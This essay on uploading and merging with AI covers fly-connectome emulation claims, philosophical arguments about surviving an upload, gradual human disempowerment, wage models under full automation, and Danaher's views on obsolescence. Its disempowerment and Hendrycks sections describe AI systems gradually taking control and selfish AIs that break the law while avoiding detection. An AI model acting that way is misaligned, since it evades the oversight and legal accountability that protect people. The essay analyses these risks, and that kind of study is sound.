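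This is an impressive result for such a crude model, and it suggests that wiring determines a lot of what a fly does. It may be less encouraging for uploading people because, as Mineault points out, flies have very similar brains to one another, and learning shapes the mammalian cortex much more. An upload of a woman's brain that reproduced what all human brains share, but not what she had learned, would be no use to her.

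Mapping mammalian brains has barely begun. The mapped cubic millimetre of mouse cortex contains about 120,000 neurons and 523 million connections, and current projects aim for ten times that volume, or 2–3% of the mouse brain. In the human sample, people have fully checked only 104 of about 16,000 cells. The price of mapping has fallen from an estimated $16,500 per neuron for the worm to about $100 for young zebrafish. At $100 per neuron, mapping a mouse brain would cost $7 billion and a human brain $8.6 trillion, and mammalian neurons are larger and harder to trace. Storing the images of one human brain would take at least 2 billion terabytes.

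Money and better software could solve these problems. Zanichelli and colleagues are more worried that a brain's activity is harder to record than its structure. Researchers can take as long as they like to scan a preserved brain, but they may never be able to record every neuron in a living mammal. Without those recordings, they would have to infer how each neuron behaves from its shape, connections and chemistry, which nobody yet knows how to do reliably.

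An emulation would also need far more computing power than Kurzweil estimates for a brain. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that a mouse would need about 10¹⁴ operations per second, the same figure Kurzweil gives for a human. At their range of 300,000 to 4 million operations per second per neuron, a human brain with 86 billion neurons would need 260 to 3,400 times his estimate. Both estimates can be right, because copying how a brain works is more demanding than matching what it can do.

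### The fly that a company said it had uploaded

On 8 March 2026, Michael Andregg, head of the San Francisco company Eon Systems, wrote, "We've uploaded a fruit fly." *No, we haven't uploaded a fly yet* (2026) quotes Eon's aim of emulating human brains "so humans can flourish in a world with superintelligence". Eon's video showed a virtual fly walking, grooming itself and feeding. The company had joined Shiu's model, which has over 125,000 neurons and 50 million connections, to an existing simulation of a fly's body. Shiu now works for Eon.

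According to Phonandroid's *Le cerveau d'une mouche a-t-il vraiment été transféré dans un ordinateur ?* (2026), Andregg claimed that the fly behaved with 91% accuracy and said he thought it was conscious in a limited way. Two neuroscientists from outside the company complained that Eon had published too little for anyone to check. Mindplex's *So has a fruit fly been uploaded?* reports that one of Eon's advisers, Kenneth Hayworth of the Brain Preservation Foundation, said he had advised the company not to announce an upload without very good evidence.

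In the most telling reply, *The digital sphinx* (2026), the biologist Bing Wen Brunton and her team connected a model of the roundworm's nervous system to a virtual fly's body. They used reinforcement learning, in which software improves by trial and error, to train a network that turned the worm model's signals into leg movements, and the fly walked.

Eon had also used reinforcement learning to connect the fly's brain to its body, so the fly's walking was poor evidence that its wiring produced the behavior. The neuroscientist Srinivas Turaga said in The Transmitter's *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models* that any random network might walk if attached to the body this way. A fair test would be to scramble the wiring, repeat the training and check whether the fly performed worse. Shiu largely agreed that "this is not a full blown copy of a fly", and suggested calling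 it a "digital twin" or "embodied model" instead.

Eon said in March that it planned to emulate a mouse within two years. A mouse brain has nearly 600 times as many neurons as the largest piece of one that anyone has mapped in detail, so the schedule looks very optimistic. The new male fly connectome could support better experiments, because it includes the nerve cord that carries commands to the legs. Amateurs have already used the connectome to make virtual flies play video games. Mineault found that most of the demonstrations he could examine relied on extra training instead of a working path from the senses to the muscles, and he concluded in September that nobody had uploaded a fly.

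*No, a Fruit Fly has not been uploaded*, published by Carboncopies, an organisation that supports brain emulation, calls for agreed standards of success. Scientists could probably agree on standards for behaviour and neural activity. A person considering uploading would also want to know whether the upload would have experiences, and whether it would be them.

### Replacing a brain piece by piece

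David Chalmers gives perhaps the best argument that people could survive the move into software. In his 2010 paper arguing for integration, he imagines surgeons replacing 1% of his brain each month with electronic parts that do exactly the same job. After 100 months he has no biological brain left. The argument runs roughly as follows.

1. Replacing 1% of a brain with parts that work in the same way does not end the person's life.
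2. If he survives each replacement, he is still the same person after all 100 of them.
3. So he survives the complete change from brain to machine.

Chalmers also thinks his consciousness would last. If it didn't, it would have to vanish suddenly or fade gradually. A sudden loss would mean that replacing one tiny part could end his consciousness entirely. If consciousness faded gradually, a patient whose experience of colour had almost gone would still say, and apparently believe, that a sunset looked as bright as ever, because the new parts do the same job as the old ones. Chalmers finds it hard to accept that someone who was thinking clearly could be so wrong about their own experience.

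This makes survival plausible, but the argument depends almost entirely on its first premise. Removing one grain from a heap of sand never seems to stop it being a heap, but removing enough of them does. Small changes may likewise add up to a death even if no single change is fatal. The argument about fading also assumes that a clear-headed person cannot be badly mistaken about whether they are conscious. Yet some people who go blind from brain damage insist that they can see. Chalmers can answer that their brains no longer work normally, whereas his patient's would. That is a good reply, but it doesn't prove that electronic parts can produce experience.

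He is more confident about gradual replacement than about destroying a brain and running a scan of it later, but researchers are currently working towards scanning dead brains. He suggests that if replacement over 100 months is safe, it may be just as safe over a day, a minute or a second, and very fast replacement begins to look like scanning and copying. Someone who feels sure that the scan would kill them can run the same argument in reverse and start to doubt gradual replacement.

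### Copies, and whether identity matters

Software is easy to copy, which raises a problem that has never arisen with brains. Suppose a technician scans Anna without harming her and starts the upload. Anna gets up from the table and goes home. The upload remembers her whole life and believes that it is Anna, but it would be odd to tell the woman at home that she now lives in a data centre, and odder still to tell her that she would survive if her body died. Kurzweil recognised this problem in his 2005 book, where he imagined hearing one morning that his copy was running well, so his old body and brain were no longer needed. He thought he might see a flaw in this reasoning.

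The upload would be exactly the same whether or not Anna died during the scan, so it seems strange that her death should turn a mere copy into Anna. If there were two uploads, they could not both be Anna, because then they would be the same person, yet they could be having different conversations in different rooms. A defender of uploading might say that she survives only if there is exactly one copy. But then her survival could depend on whether a technician in another building had kept a backup.

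The British philosopher Derek Parfit thought people were wrong to care so much about identity. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984) he imagined surgeons dividing a person's brain and putting each half into a new body, and he assumed that either half could support a full mental life. If only one operation succeeded, most people would say that the patient had survived. If both succeeded, there would be two people, and neither could be identical to the patient. Yet two successes can hardly be as bad as dying. Parfit concluded that what matters is a continuing chain of memories, intentions and character, and that this can matter just as much when it branches. He thought any reliable cause of the chain would do, so a computer could continue it.

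This deals with duplication better than any rule about counting copies, but it rests on a premise that many people reject. The philosopher Bernard Williams observed in 1970 that someone who learns they will be tortured tomorrow takes little comfort in hearing that all their memories will be wiped first. They seem to expect the pain to be theirs even though the chain will be broken. Parfit's view also offers Anna nothing if the upload has no experiences, since it would then have records of her life but no memories in the sense he cared about.

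Even on Parfit's view, the merger might preserve less than Kurzweil hopes. The links Parfit valued come in degrees. A mind of 2045 with a million times Anna's capacity might remember everything about her but share few of her tastes, friendships or plans. An 80-year-old may also have little in common with the child she once was, and most people don't regard growing up as a kind of death. But the merged mind would have changed far more in much less time.

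### Schneider's objection to merging

Susan Schneider thinks that people who merge with AI may be killing themselves without realising it. In a 2019 article for the *Financial Times* she adapted a story by the science-fiction writer Greg Egan. In the story, everyone has a small computer called a jewel in their head from birth. The jewel learns to imitate the brain until the two always produce the same thoughts and behaviour. In adulthood, people have their brains removed and let the jewel take over. Schneider argues that the person was the brain all along, so the operation kills them, even though their family would see no difference.

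The story fits Kurzweil's plan well, because his cloud layers would also develop alongside a living brain that later died. If Schneider is right, the person would die with the brain, even though it had supplied only a millionth of the capacity, and the cloud part would live on as somebody else.

In *Artificial You* (2019), Schneider argues that an enhancement could end a person even if Kurzweil and other enthusiasts are right about what a person is. Kurzweil believes that a person is a pattern of information, which could in principle move from brain to computer. Schneider replies that anyone who believes this needs to say how much the pattern can change before the person is gone. Adding a little memory is presumably harmless, but multiplying someone's intelligence and removing their bad habits might not be, and there is no agreed way to tell.

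Schneider's own position also depends on an unproved premise. She thinks survival requires the brain to continue existing, or at least an unbroken path through space and time, which an upload would not have. But the brain replaces most of its molecules over a lifetime, and people survive that. If new molecules are acceptable because they do the same work in the same place, Chalmers can ask why an electronic neuron in that place would be any worse. Schneider could answer that carbon-based cells might have some property that consciousness needs and silicon lacks, though no one has identified such a property.

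She proposes a test in which surgeons would replace a small part of the brain that supports conscious experience with a chip, perhaps in a patient who needed the operation anyway, and ask the patient what had changed. If patients kept reporting that part of their vision had disappeared, and no redesign of the chip helped, that would be a good reason to avoid merging. A favourable result would be harder to interpret. A chip that perfectly imitated the tissue it replaced would send the same signals as before, so the patient would say that everything seemed normal whether or not it did.

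A complete upload raises the same problem. If it worked as its designers intended, it would remember lying down for the scan and would say it had survived. It would say this whether Chalmers or Schneider was right, so no number of such reports would settle the question.

The philosopher Nicholas Agar argued in *Humanity's End* (2010) that this uncertainty should lead anyone with a reasonable alternative to refuse uploading. A dying patient risks very little by agreeing to a scan, but a healthy woman of forty who uploads to keep up with AI risks the rest of her life. Her employer doesn't share that risk, because the upload will do the same work whether or not she survives.

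## An economy and a state that no longer need people

An employer who can get the same work from an upload, or from an AI that was never a person, has no reason to keep paying a human to do it. If most employers were in that position, people could lose more than their wages, since companies and governments have treated people well partly because they needed them. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by the AI researcher Jan Kulveit and his colleagues, develops this idea. It describes how humans could lose influence in small steps as economies, states and cultures come to depend less on them, even if no AI seizes power.

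### How people could lose influence without a takeover

Companies pay people because they need workers, and people spend their wages on things they want. If AI does the work more cheaply, the wages disappear, and so does most people's influence over what companies make. Kulveit and colleagues also expect AI to take over from people in deciding on investment, hiring and production.

Culture has also depended on people, because beliefs and customs used to spread only from person to person. A custom that killed or impoverished everyone who followed it therefore tended to die out. AI systems can already write songs, news and arguments, and keep people company. Once they can also keep an economy running, a belief that makes people passive or miserable could spread without ruining the society that holds it.

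Governments need taxes, soldiers, officials and a population that mostly obeys. A ruler who treats people badly enough risks strikes, falling revenue and an army that refuses to shoot. If AI systems generated the state's revenue, staffed its offices and fought its wars, people could no longer put pressure on rulers by withholding taxes, labor or military service.

*Position* (2026), which argues for a tax on AI use, compares this future to countries whose governments live on oil money and so have less reason to look after their citizens. It names Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman, and claims that most people in such states live in abject poverty. That is wrong about Saudi Arabia, where the government has spent much of its oil money on subsidies, free health care and public-sector jobs. But Saudis cannot vote their rulers out, so the comparison is better evidence that people would become politically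 marginal than that they would become poor. Norway has also earned a lot from oil but is still a democracy, perhaps because it was one before it found the oil.

Kulveit and colleagues think losses in one area would speed up losses in the others. A company that has automated its work might use the profits to lobby for lower taxes on AI. A government that depends on the company's revenue has a reason to agree, and AI-written media might persuade voters that this is progress. Companies and states that keep people involved out of principle would have higher costs and might lose business or wars to those that don't.

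### Whether owners and voters would still be in charge

The researcher Tom Davidson, in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, objects that people without wages may still have an income. People own the companies, land and computers, and they could have faithful AI systems invest for them. If AI systems earned nothing for themselves, all the income would go to human owners. If they did earn wages, competition from new copies might keep their pay low, and governments could tax those wages at more than 50%. People with money would also decide which songs and films made a profit.

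Few people own much capital, so Davidson expects power to end up with a small number of investors, executives and officials. He considers this a real danger, but a different one from all humans losing control. He finds it hard to see how the presidents of the United States and China, or the heads of the big AI companies, would lose their power if alignment is solved. He guesses that all humans losing control in this way is about ten times less likely than extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI.

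The distinction makes little difference to most people, because someone with no savings is about equally powerless whether a thousand people run the world or nobody does. It matters more for prevention, since others at least know whom to persuade or oppose if a few people are still in charge.

Kulveit replied in *Also very rough response* that shares and land are worth something only while a state enforces the owner's rights. Davidson answered that this is already true. Somebody replying on Kulveit's behalf pointed out that a worker who loses her savings can still earn, whereas a pensioner who loses his pension may starve. They also noted that most Americans and Canadians had no legal way to invest in OpenAI or Anthropic, however good their advisers were. The second point seems to help Davidson's case more than Kulveit's, since it suggests wealth would go to the few people who can invest.

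Kulveit also doubts that the people at the top of a state control it. British tax collectors still work in the king's name, but the king has almost no say in what they collect or how the government spends it. Kulveit expects a government's AI systems to serve the institution, while its human leaders sign whatever the systems produce. If the systems served the president personally, the country would become a dictatorship, and Kulveit expects citizens and the rest of the state to fight that.

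A commenter in the same discussion objected that kings did not lose their power quietly. Charles I and Louis XVI were executed, and James II was deposed. Later British kings gave way partly because they had seen what could happen to kings who resisted. The example supports Kulveit's claim that a ruler can end up with a title and no power, but it is weak evidence that this would happen without conflict.

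Davidson wonders why leaders with truthful AI advisers would not see the danger and change course. One of Kulveit's co-authors answers that some of them might accept a bargain in which they are rich and powerful for a hundred years and then their AI takes over. Their rivals might have to accept similar bargains to keep up. Even with better advice, leaders who wanted to stop this together would still have to agree on who gave up what.

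On culture, Kulveit observes that people who produce a lot of content can shape what others want, even if they have little money. He mentions anonymous accounts run from India and Pakistan that influence political argument in the United States. Another commenter replies that people have limited attention. If groups that favoured human control ran 1% of the AI systems producing content, their content might still be as engaging as everyone else's, and people might prefer it. This is a good answer if people freely choose what they see, but a weaker one if a company's recommendation software selects it for them.

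Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects more broadly that Kulveit and colleagues describe how each loss leads to more losses but leave out conflict and organised resistance. People who expect to lose their jobs may strike, campaign or vote for bans long before AI can replace them. A rumour can cause a run on a healthy bank, and the mere expectation of powerful AI might likewise cause an upheaval, which Jedlička calls a social singularity.

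That makes a smooth decline less likely, but resistance would have to come early. A strike works because the employer needs the strikers, and workers will have much less to bargain with once AI can do their jobs. Before then, they would need to win protections that last after their bargaining power has gone.

Votes might provide such protection. *How to Count AIs* (2026), which proposes legal entities for AI agents, responds to the worry about disempowerment by noting that humans will keep the power to vote, elect representatives and regulate AI. Votes are a better safeguard than wages because they do not depend on anyone's output. But *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) notes that in a democracy, voters and governments have some control over each other. Voters can remove a government that ignores their goals, but a government can also weaken voters by restricting what they say. A government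 that no longer needed its citizens' work would have less to lose by imposing such restrictions.

### What a wage becomes when a computer could earn it

In *We Won't be Missed*, the economist Pascual Restrepo (2025) thinks people would still be paid for work even if computers could do every job. He assumes that people learn to do all economically valuable work with computers, including physical work through machines, and that the amount of computing grows without limit.

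Computing would still be scarce at any given moment. A computer that does an accountant's work cannot do something else at the same time, so an employer will pay the accountant for the computing she saves:

wage = value of what one unit of computing produces × units needed to replace the worker

The wage cannot stay above this level, because the employer would switch to a computer. If the accountant can do several kinds of work, she earns the most from the kind that takes the most computing to automate.

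Some jobs might pay less than the formula gives. Restrepo separates bottleneck work, which must expand if the economy is to keep growing, from supplementary work, which doesn't have to. Energy, food production, science and defence are probably bottlenecks, while hospitality, crafts and live performance are probably supplementary. Computers eventually take part in all bottleneck work, though people may do some of it too. Some supplementary work may remain entirely human, but only because it pays too little to be worth automating.

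The model also limits how much of the economy's income can go to workers:

labour's share of income ≤ human computing ÷ (machine computing + human computing)

Human computing here means the amount of computing it would take to replace every worker. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an economy has 100 workers, that replacing each one would take 50 units of computing, and that each unit produces $1 a day. Human computing is then 5,000 units.

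| Machine computing | Total income per day | Wage per worker | Labour's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 units | $10,000 | $50 | 50% |
| 95,000 units | $100,000 | $50 | 5% |
| 995,000 units | $1,000,000 | $50 | 0.5% |

The workers in the table get no poorer, but the economy grows a hundredfold and they receive none of the gain unless they own some of the computers.

The real economy is far from the top row. Restrepo estimates that the world's computers combined can perform about 10²¹ operations per second, and a human brain 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁸. At 10¹⁶ per worker, all those computers could replace only 100,000 people. Replacing 4 billion workers would take 40,000 times as much computing. By his figures, world computing grew about a thousandfold between 2007 and 2023, and at that pace a 40,000-fold increase would take roughly 25 years. It could take less time, because computing for AI has recently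 grown faster. An AI may also need far less computing than a brain to do the same job, which would shorten the time further and lower the wage.

Pay might fall gradually or suddenly. If computing power is scarce, Restrepo expects workers to move step by step out of the tasks that computers take over. If computing power is plentiful and companies lack only software that works, a wage can drop as soon as that software arrives. An interpreter might earn a high salary for years because AI can do all of the job except live negotiations, then lose most of that salary in the month when AI learns to do those too.

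### Whether workers would be poorer

Restrepo argues that workers as a group would earn at least as much as in an economy with no AI. If they earned less, some could move to an area without AI, produce things the old way and get their old pay. An efficient economy must therefore pay them at least that much.

The argument depends on labour and computing being the only scarce resources, as Restrepo acknowledges. People who moved to the area without AI would also need land and energy, and might have to outbid data centres for them. He replies that the combined income from wages and land would still rise, and that people own the land. But most adults can work for pay, and many of them own no land.

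In *Discussion*, a response to Restrepo's paper, Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025) are less sure that workers would gain. Restrepo's comparison starts from an economy without any AI, so it doesn't show that workers would do better than they do in today's partly automated one. Wages have historically fallen when automation took over the most expert parts of a job. The owners of AI companies might also gain so much political power that workers would no longer receive the full value of what they produce.

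Thompson and colleagues also question whether computing will keep growing as Restrepo assumes. The yearly improvement in ordinary processors' performance per dollar fell from 48% in 1994–2004 to 8% in 2008–2013, though the chips used for AI kept improving for longer. Automation can also be possible long before it is cheap. They cite a 2024 estimate that people would remain cheaper for some visual tasks for decades, even if the cost of automating those tasks halved every year.

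These doubts apply more to the timing and the level of wages than to the collapse in labour's share. If the economy can grow by adding computers but not much by adding people, labour's share will shrink even if wages rise somewhat.

Employment figures so far don't show a general loss of work. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025), Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen found that employment of Americans aged 22 to 25 in the jobs most exposed to AI had fallen by 13% relative to employment in less exposed jobs. Their August 2026 update put the gap at 19%. Young workers may be the easiest to replace because they mostly do routine tasks, and a firm can stop hiring them without firing anyone. But AI may not explain the whole gap. Software companies, for example, hired heavily during the pandemic and cut back when interest rates rose.

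Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard found no such effect in *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (2025). They surveyed 25,000 Danish workers in 11 exposed occupations and linked the answers to official records of pay and hours. Workers who used chatbots saved some time, but their pay and hours did not change significantly, and the researchers could rule out all but very small average effects. The data end in 2024, before most companies had agents that could finish long tasks alone.

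The two findings are compatible, since an average over all workers can hide a loss among beginners. Neither is much evidence about the distant future Restrepo describes. In his model, total wages can rise while particular groups lose badly, so a stable average would not be strong evidence against his forecast.

### Emulated workers

Merging might help if it raised people's productivity as fast as AI improves. In *The Age of Em* (2016), the economist Robin Hanson worked out the consequences of the most complete form of merging. He imagines that brain emulations, or ems, arrive before any other kind of human-level AI and take over nearly all work.

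Employers can copy an em. If one costs $1 an hour to run and the job pays $5, someone can run another copy and keep $4. People would keep adding copies until the wage fell close to $1. Population growth has pushed wages down before, but more slowly, because raising a worker takes about twenty years, while copying an em takes very little time. Hanson expects most ems to be copies of fewer than a thousand unusually productive people. A typical em would run about a thousand times as fast as a human brain, and the economy might double every month or so.

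Biological humans could not earn a living in this economy. Those who owned shares or land would become rich as their investments grew. Those who owned nothing would depend on charity, relatives or the state. Hanson thinks most people could have a comfortable retirement if they acquired assets or insurance in time, but many people now have almost no assets.

Minds of human origin would thus keep working after uploading, but their labour would be almost worthless. A person who uploaded to stay useful would compete with copies of the best workers in the world and with copies of herself.

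Hanson's assumption that ems come first also looks doubtful now, since AI systems already do paid work and nobody has emulated even a fly. Ems would therefore have to compete with AI as well as with each other. Zanichelli and colleagues' estimates imply that an em needs at least 260 times as much computing power as Kurzweil thinks is enough to match a brain. If an AI could do a job with Kurzweil's amount, an em doing the same job would earn at most 1/260 of what it cost to run, so it would need savings or a subsidy to keep running.

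A related problem is that a merger that keeps the brain may not raise a person's income. Before full automation, people and computers usually multiply each other's output, but in the long run of Restrepo's model, their outputs only add together. Suppose one of the $50 workers in the table owns 1,000 units of computing, which brings her income to $1,050 a day. If she connects the computers to her brain, her income stays the same unless the two can do something together that neither could do apart. She earns the extra $1,000 by owning the computers, whether or not she has the surgery.

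A defender of merging could reject Restrepo's assumption that a unit of human work is interchangeable with a certain amount of computing, so that the output of the two simply adds up. A brain joined to a machine might be a new kind of worker that he doesn't consider. That is possible, but teams of humans and chess engines also seemed to be a new kind of player until the engines improved so much that the human partner added little.

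### Whether competition would drop the human part

Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, thinks competition will push people out of decision-making even where they would prefer to stay involved. In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023), he argues that natural selection can act on AI systems because they vary, some do better than others, and people copy the successful ones. He imagines a company whose AI has written good advertisements for a year under careful supervision. The company stops checking the advertisements, then gives the AI a vaguer goal, and eventually lets it control a bank account and hire staff. Competitors that keep supervising every step are slower and lose customers.

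Hendrycks also expects the most successful AIs to be selfish. An AI with the rule "don't get caught breaking the law" has more options than one that never breaks the law, so it may make more money. If so, safe designs by careful developers would not be enough, because the more profitable designs sold by less careful developers would spread.

His argument extends easily to people who merge with AI. Suppose a merged worker does a job well, but the biological part costs money and slows the work. A company that leaves that part out can charge less. Other companies copy it, and after a while systems with no person in them do most of the work, even if nobody dislikes people or wants them gone.

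This works only if the human part hinders more than it helps, which may be false where a single missed mistake can kill somebody. The human part would also have to remain a burden after engineers had tried to reduce that burden, for instance by consulting the person only about a few important decisions.

The speed of the change depends on how large a disadvantage firms face if they keep people involved. Davidson complains that Kulveit and colleagues leave this vague. Suppose that fully automated firms start with 1% of a market, and the rest belongs to firms that keep people involved, whose sales grow by 5% a year. The automated firms would need about 99 years to reach half the market if their sales grew by 10% a year, but only about 13 if they grew by 50%. People would have plenty of time to respond through new laws or a change in public taste in the slower case, and much less in the faster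 one.

Hendrycks expects selection to be very quick, because millions of AI generations could pass within a human lifetime. But copying a program doesn't test it in a market. A company may need months to learn whether a new design brings in more customers, and regulators may take years to discover that it has broken the law. AI systems that compete directly with each other, as in automated trading, could be tested much faster.

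The outcome also depends on who does the selecting. Wolves that lived near people became dogs largely because people kept the friendly ones. Buyers who can tell which AI systems are honest may favour them in the same way, and courts can bankrupt a company whose AI breaks the law. Selfish designs gain an advantage mostly where their behaviour is hidden or the harm falls on people outside the sale. There are many such cases, but Hendrycks's conclusion still depends on how well people can inspect AI systems.

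Selection might be weakest among the countries and companies that lead in AI. Davidson points out that there are only a few of them, so their leaders might be able to agree on limits. But even two rivals can race each other to disaster, especially if each believes the other is cheating.

### What could keep people influential

Owning computers would give people an income without requiring them to be useful. In the last row of the table, computers earn $995,000 a day. A 10% tax on that would raise $99,500, which is $995 for each of the 100 workers, or about twenty times their wage. Even a small tax could make everybody comfortable if AI produced that much. Restrepo suggests a universal income, or treating computing as a public resource and sharing the returns.

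Such a tax would be hard to introduce and maintain. *Position* proposes that governments tax AI use early, before they lose their reasons to care about citizens. Alaska has paid its residents a yearly dividend from its oil fund since 1982, which suggests that such schemes can last. But in 2016 the governor cut the payment by about half. People who depend on a dividend need some way to defend it, so ownership gives them lasting influence only if they also have political power.

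Votes can give people power as long as somebody enforces the result. A president who loses an election usually leaves because officials, judges and soldiers would otherwise stop obeying. If AI systems did those jobs, enforcing the result would require them to follow the constitution even when the president ordered them not to. Merging with AI adds another problem if uploaded minds can vote, because a rich candidate could make a million copies of a supporter before election day. A country with uploaded minds would have to deny some of them the vote or give up the principle of one vote per person.

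Laws could also reserve certain decisions for people. Such laws are easiest to keep where foreign competition hardly matters. A country that requires human judges for prison sentences pays a little more for its courts, but it can't lose that work to foreign courts. But if a country required a person to approve every share trade, trading would soon move abroad. People who approve decisions also need enough time and skill to refuse them, or their approval will become a formality.

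The small number of suppliers might make such limits easier to enforce. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* cites a 2025 estimate that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google handled 88% of the language-model use that businesses bought through programming interfaces. A regulator could reach most of that market by dealing with three companies. But with so few suppliers, a fault in one company's model could affect thousands of businesses at once.

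People might also keep an advantage in work where customers want a human to do it. Thompson and colleagues give the example of athletes, whose struggle is much of why people watch them. Restrepo doubts that this preference matters as much elsewhere. He asks whether a parent would keep a sick child from a far better AI doctor because it wasn't human. He is probably right about medicine, but people still pay to watch human chess players, even though a phone would beat them every time.

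This advantage could provide many jobs, but it wouldn't give people much power over a government, which can function without athletes. Merging with AI might even reduce the advantage, since spectators who pay to watch a human sprinter may pay less to watch one whose implant controls her stride.

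## Would it be bad to matter less?

Suppose machines did most of the work in a country that gave everyone a good income and a secure vote. Some people would still mind that little depended on them. In *Automation and Utopia*, John Danaher (2019) asks whether they would be right to mind, and whether becoming more like machines would help. He is optimistic about automation but thinks merging with machines is the wrong response to it.

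His book opens with the claim that "human obsolescence is imminent". In the FUTURES Podcast interview *Cyborg or Virtual Utopia?*, he admitted that this was partly hyperbole. He meant that what people do makes less and less difference in one area after another. By his figures, farming employed more than half of the workforce in many European countries a century ago and now employs less than 5% in most of them.

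Danaher would welcome the end of paid work, because he thinks it is bad for most people most of the time, often in ways they don't notice. His evidence includes a Gallup survey in which only 15% of the world's workers felt engaged by their work. *What are we going to do?* (Dublin Review of Books, 2019) objects that a single answer to such a complicated question can mislead. The objection is fair, since someone can be bored at work and still be proud of what the job pays for.

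Danaher is much more worried about automation in the rest of life. When people leave a task to a machine, they no longer bring about the result themselves. He fears that they will become "moral patients", who receive good things but do little to produce them. His example is the passengers in the film *WALL-E*, who float around in chairs, eating and watching screens, while robots run their spaceship. Few viewers would want to join them, even though they are safe and comfortable.

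### What automation does to achievement

Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players of the board game Go, retired in November 2019. The program AlphaGo had beaten him 4–1 three years earlier, and he said that he would not be at the top even if he became number one. Danaher and Nyholm (2020), in *Automation, work and the achievement gap*, begin with his case and ask what other workers might lose. They judge an achievement by four things:

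- how valuable the result is
- how much the person did to cause it, as opposed to luck
- how much effort, time or training it took
- how freely the person chose to do it

They expect automation to weaken the first three. A mechanic who maintains a factory's robots is like a member of a musician's road crew, whose work is necessary but less valuable than the performance. An Amazon warehouse worker may run around all day, but software plans the route. People who direct machines keep more of the credit, though even AlphaGo's designers did not work out its winning moves.

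Particular achievements could disappear in this way, but people may not achieve less overall, because someone with an AI can attempt things that used to be hopeless. A biologist who cures a disease with an AI's help has surely achieved more than one who works alone for forty years and fails.

Merging has similar benefits and drawbacks. Suppose an analyst has an implant that suggests answers, and these seem to her like her own ideas. Her results may be more valuable, but she does less to cause them and puts in less effort. If the implant counts as part of her, as Otto's notebook perhaps counts as part of him, then she does cause the results and deserves credit for them. But she still has not put in the years of practice that would make the same answers impressive from someone else.

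### The cyborg utopia

Danaher considers two ways to protect people from becoming passive. In the first, which he calls the cyborg utopia, people merge with machines and so remain useful. In a review of Danaher's book, also titled *Automation and Utopia*, Pitts explains that this would let humans keep the "cognitive niche", the position their intelligence has given them among other species.

Danaher also sees attractions that have nothing to do with usefulness. He told FUTURES Podcast that he admires Neil Harbisson, a colour-blind artist with an antenna in his skull that turns colours into vibrations he can hear. Harbisson has a sense that no human had before, and it does not put him in competition with machines. Danaher thinks a good society should keep opening up such possibilities. Modified bodies might also help people explore space, which would give scientists and artists new problems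 more or less indefinitely.

He is much less keen on upgrading people so that they can compete with AI. Like Ball, he expects workers to compete over implants, as they already do over education. Stronger workers might bargain for better pay, depending on who gets the implants. He expects the first useful devices to be something like exoskeletons for warehouse workers, which would make people faster at some of the least pleasant jobs. The benefits may also be a long way off. Philosophers spent years debating drugs that would make people cleverer, but the drugs brought only minor improvements.

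Danaher's dislike of work strongly affects his view of the cyborg utopia. Pitts reports that Danaher rejects it partly because it would prolong employment and make a universal basic income less likely. A reader who enjoys her job might count the same prediction in favour of merging.

An enhancement can also go out of date. *Technological Change and Human Obsolescence*, a later paper by Danaher, describes the philosopher Robert Sparrow's argument about this. If the technology improves quickly, someone enhanced in 2040 will fall behind someone who waited until 2045, and will probably wish she had waited too. Longer lives would make this worse, since a person might live for 1,000 years and be obsolete for 950 of them. The argument applies directly to brain implants, which are harder to replace than phones.

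Danaher replies that automation is a more likely threat than enhanced humans, and perhaps an easier one to live with. When a factory closes because nobody wants its product any more, the workers may support each other. If the owners instead fire half of them for poor performance, the workers are more likely to resent each other. He concludes that being outdone by other people hurts more than being outdone by machines. If he is right, merging could make people feel worse about becoming obsolete, because it would turn a loss that everyone shares into a contest between those with better and worse implants.

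### The virtual utopia

Danaher prefers what he calls a virtual utopia, in which people spend their lives on games and other pursuits they freely choose. Pitts explains that this life is virtual because not much depends on the outcome. Nobody starves if they play badly, but the friendships they form and the skills they learn are real. People could use headsets or simulated worlds, but they would not need them.

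You On AI Field Guide's *The Virtual Utopia* traces the idea to the philosopher Bernard Suits, who defined playing a game as voluntarily trying to overcome unnecessary obstacles. A golfer who carried the ball to the hole and dropped it in would not be playing golf, and neither would one who had a robot carry it for her. Games therefore protect achievement from automation in a way that jobs do not, because the player's goal includes playing the game herself.

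The virtual utopia also has practical advantages. It doesn't depend on any particular invention, and people who want different lives can play different games instead of fighting over one ideal. A reviewer in the Dublin Review of Books wanted more about studying for its own sake, an activity that seems to fit the scheme well.

Pitts complains that Danaher does not explain how people would protect themselves from the owners of virtual worlds, or how unequal those worlds might be. A simulated world with a million players probably runs on some company's computers, and the company could raise its prices or change the rules. Danaher's plan is therefore safest for the pursuits that need the least technology, such as chess on a physical board, which people can play without a company's permission.

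It also solves only part of the problem he began with. A keen chess player is far more active than the passengers in *WALL-E*, but she may have no more say than they do over the machines that grow her food and run her hospital. If people should mind becoming moral patients, they would need some control over what happens outside the game as well as a good game to play.

Danaher seems to have become more relaxed about this. In the later paper, he defines obsolescence as a mismatch between what a person can do and what their society demands, and he recommends a "culture of obsolescence" that demands less of people. He doubts that anyone could become obsolete at everything, because there is no fixed list of human purposes and people value some activities for their own sake. He even thinks obsolescence can be freeing. The French writer Anne-Thérèse de Lambert observed in the eighteenth century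 that old age released women from worrying about what others thought of them. But Danaher concedes that being useless to a bad regime is an advantage only if the regime leaves useless people alone.

Danaher tests this view on an imaginary surgeon called Albert, who trains for twenty years and is about to start work when a robot surgeon appears that is better in every way. He agrees that this is bad for Albert, but suggests that Albert wanted a career mostly because his culture offered him few other routes to fulfilment. That may be true, but it would be little comfort to Albert. It also leaves unclear what Albert has lost. If he wanted patients to recover, the robot has given him that.

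### Needed, influential, skilled or best

People who say they want to matter may want any of several things. Ruth, an imaginary amateur, wins her town's chess championship at sixty after thirty years of trying.

| | Ruth | What better machines do to it |
|---|---|---|
| Being needed | No, the tournament would have gone ahead without her | People lose it wherever a machine does the job as well for less |
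| Making a difference | A little, to her opponents and friends | It shrinks as machines make more of the decisions |
| Achieving something difficult | Yes | It survives if she plays without their help |
| Ranking above others | First in her town, but worse than any phone | It depends on whom she compares herself with |

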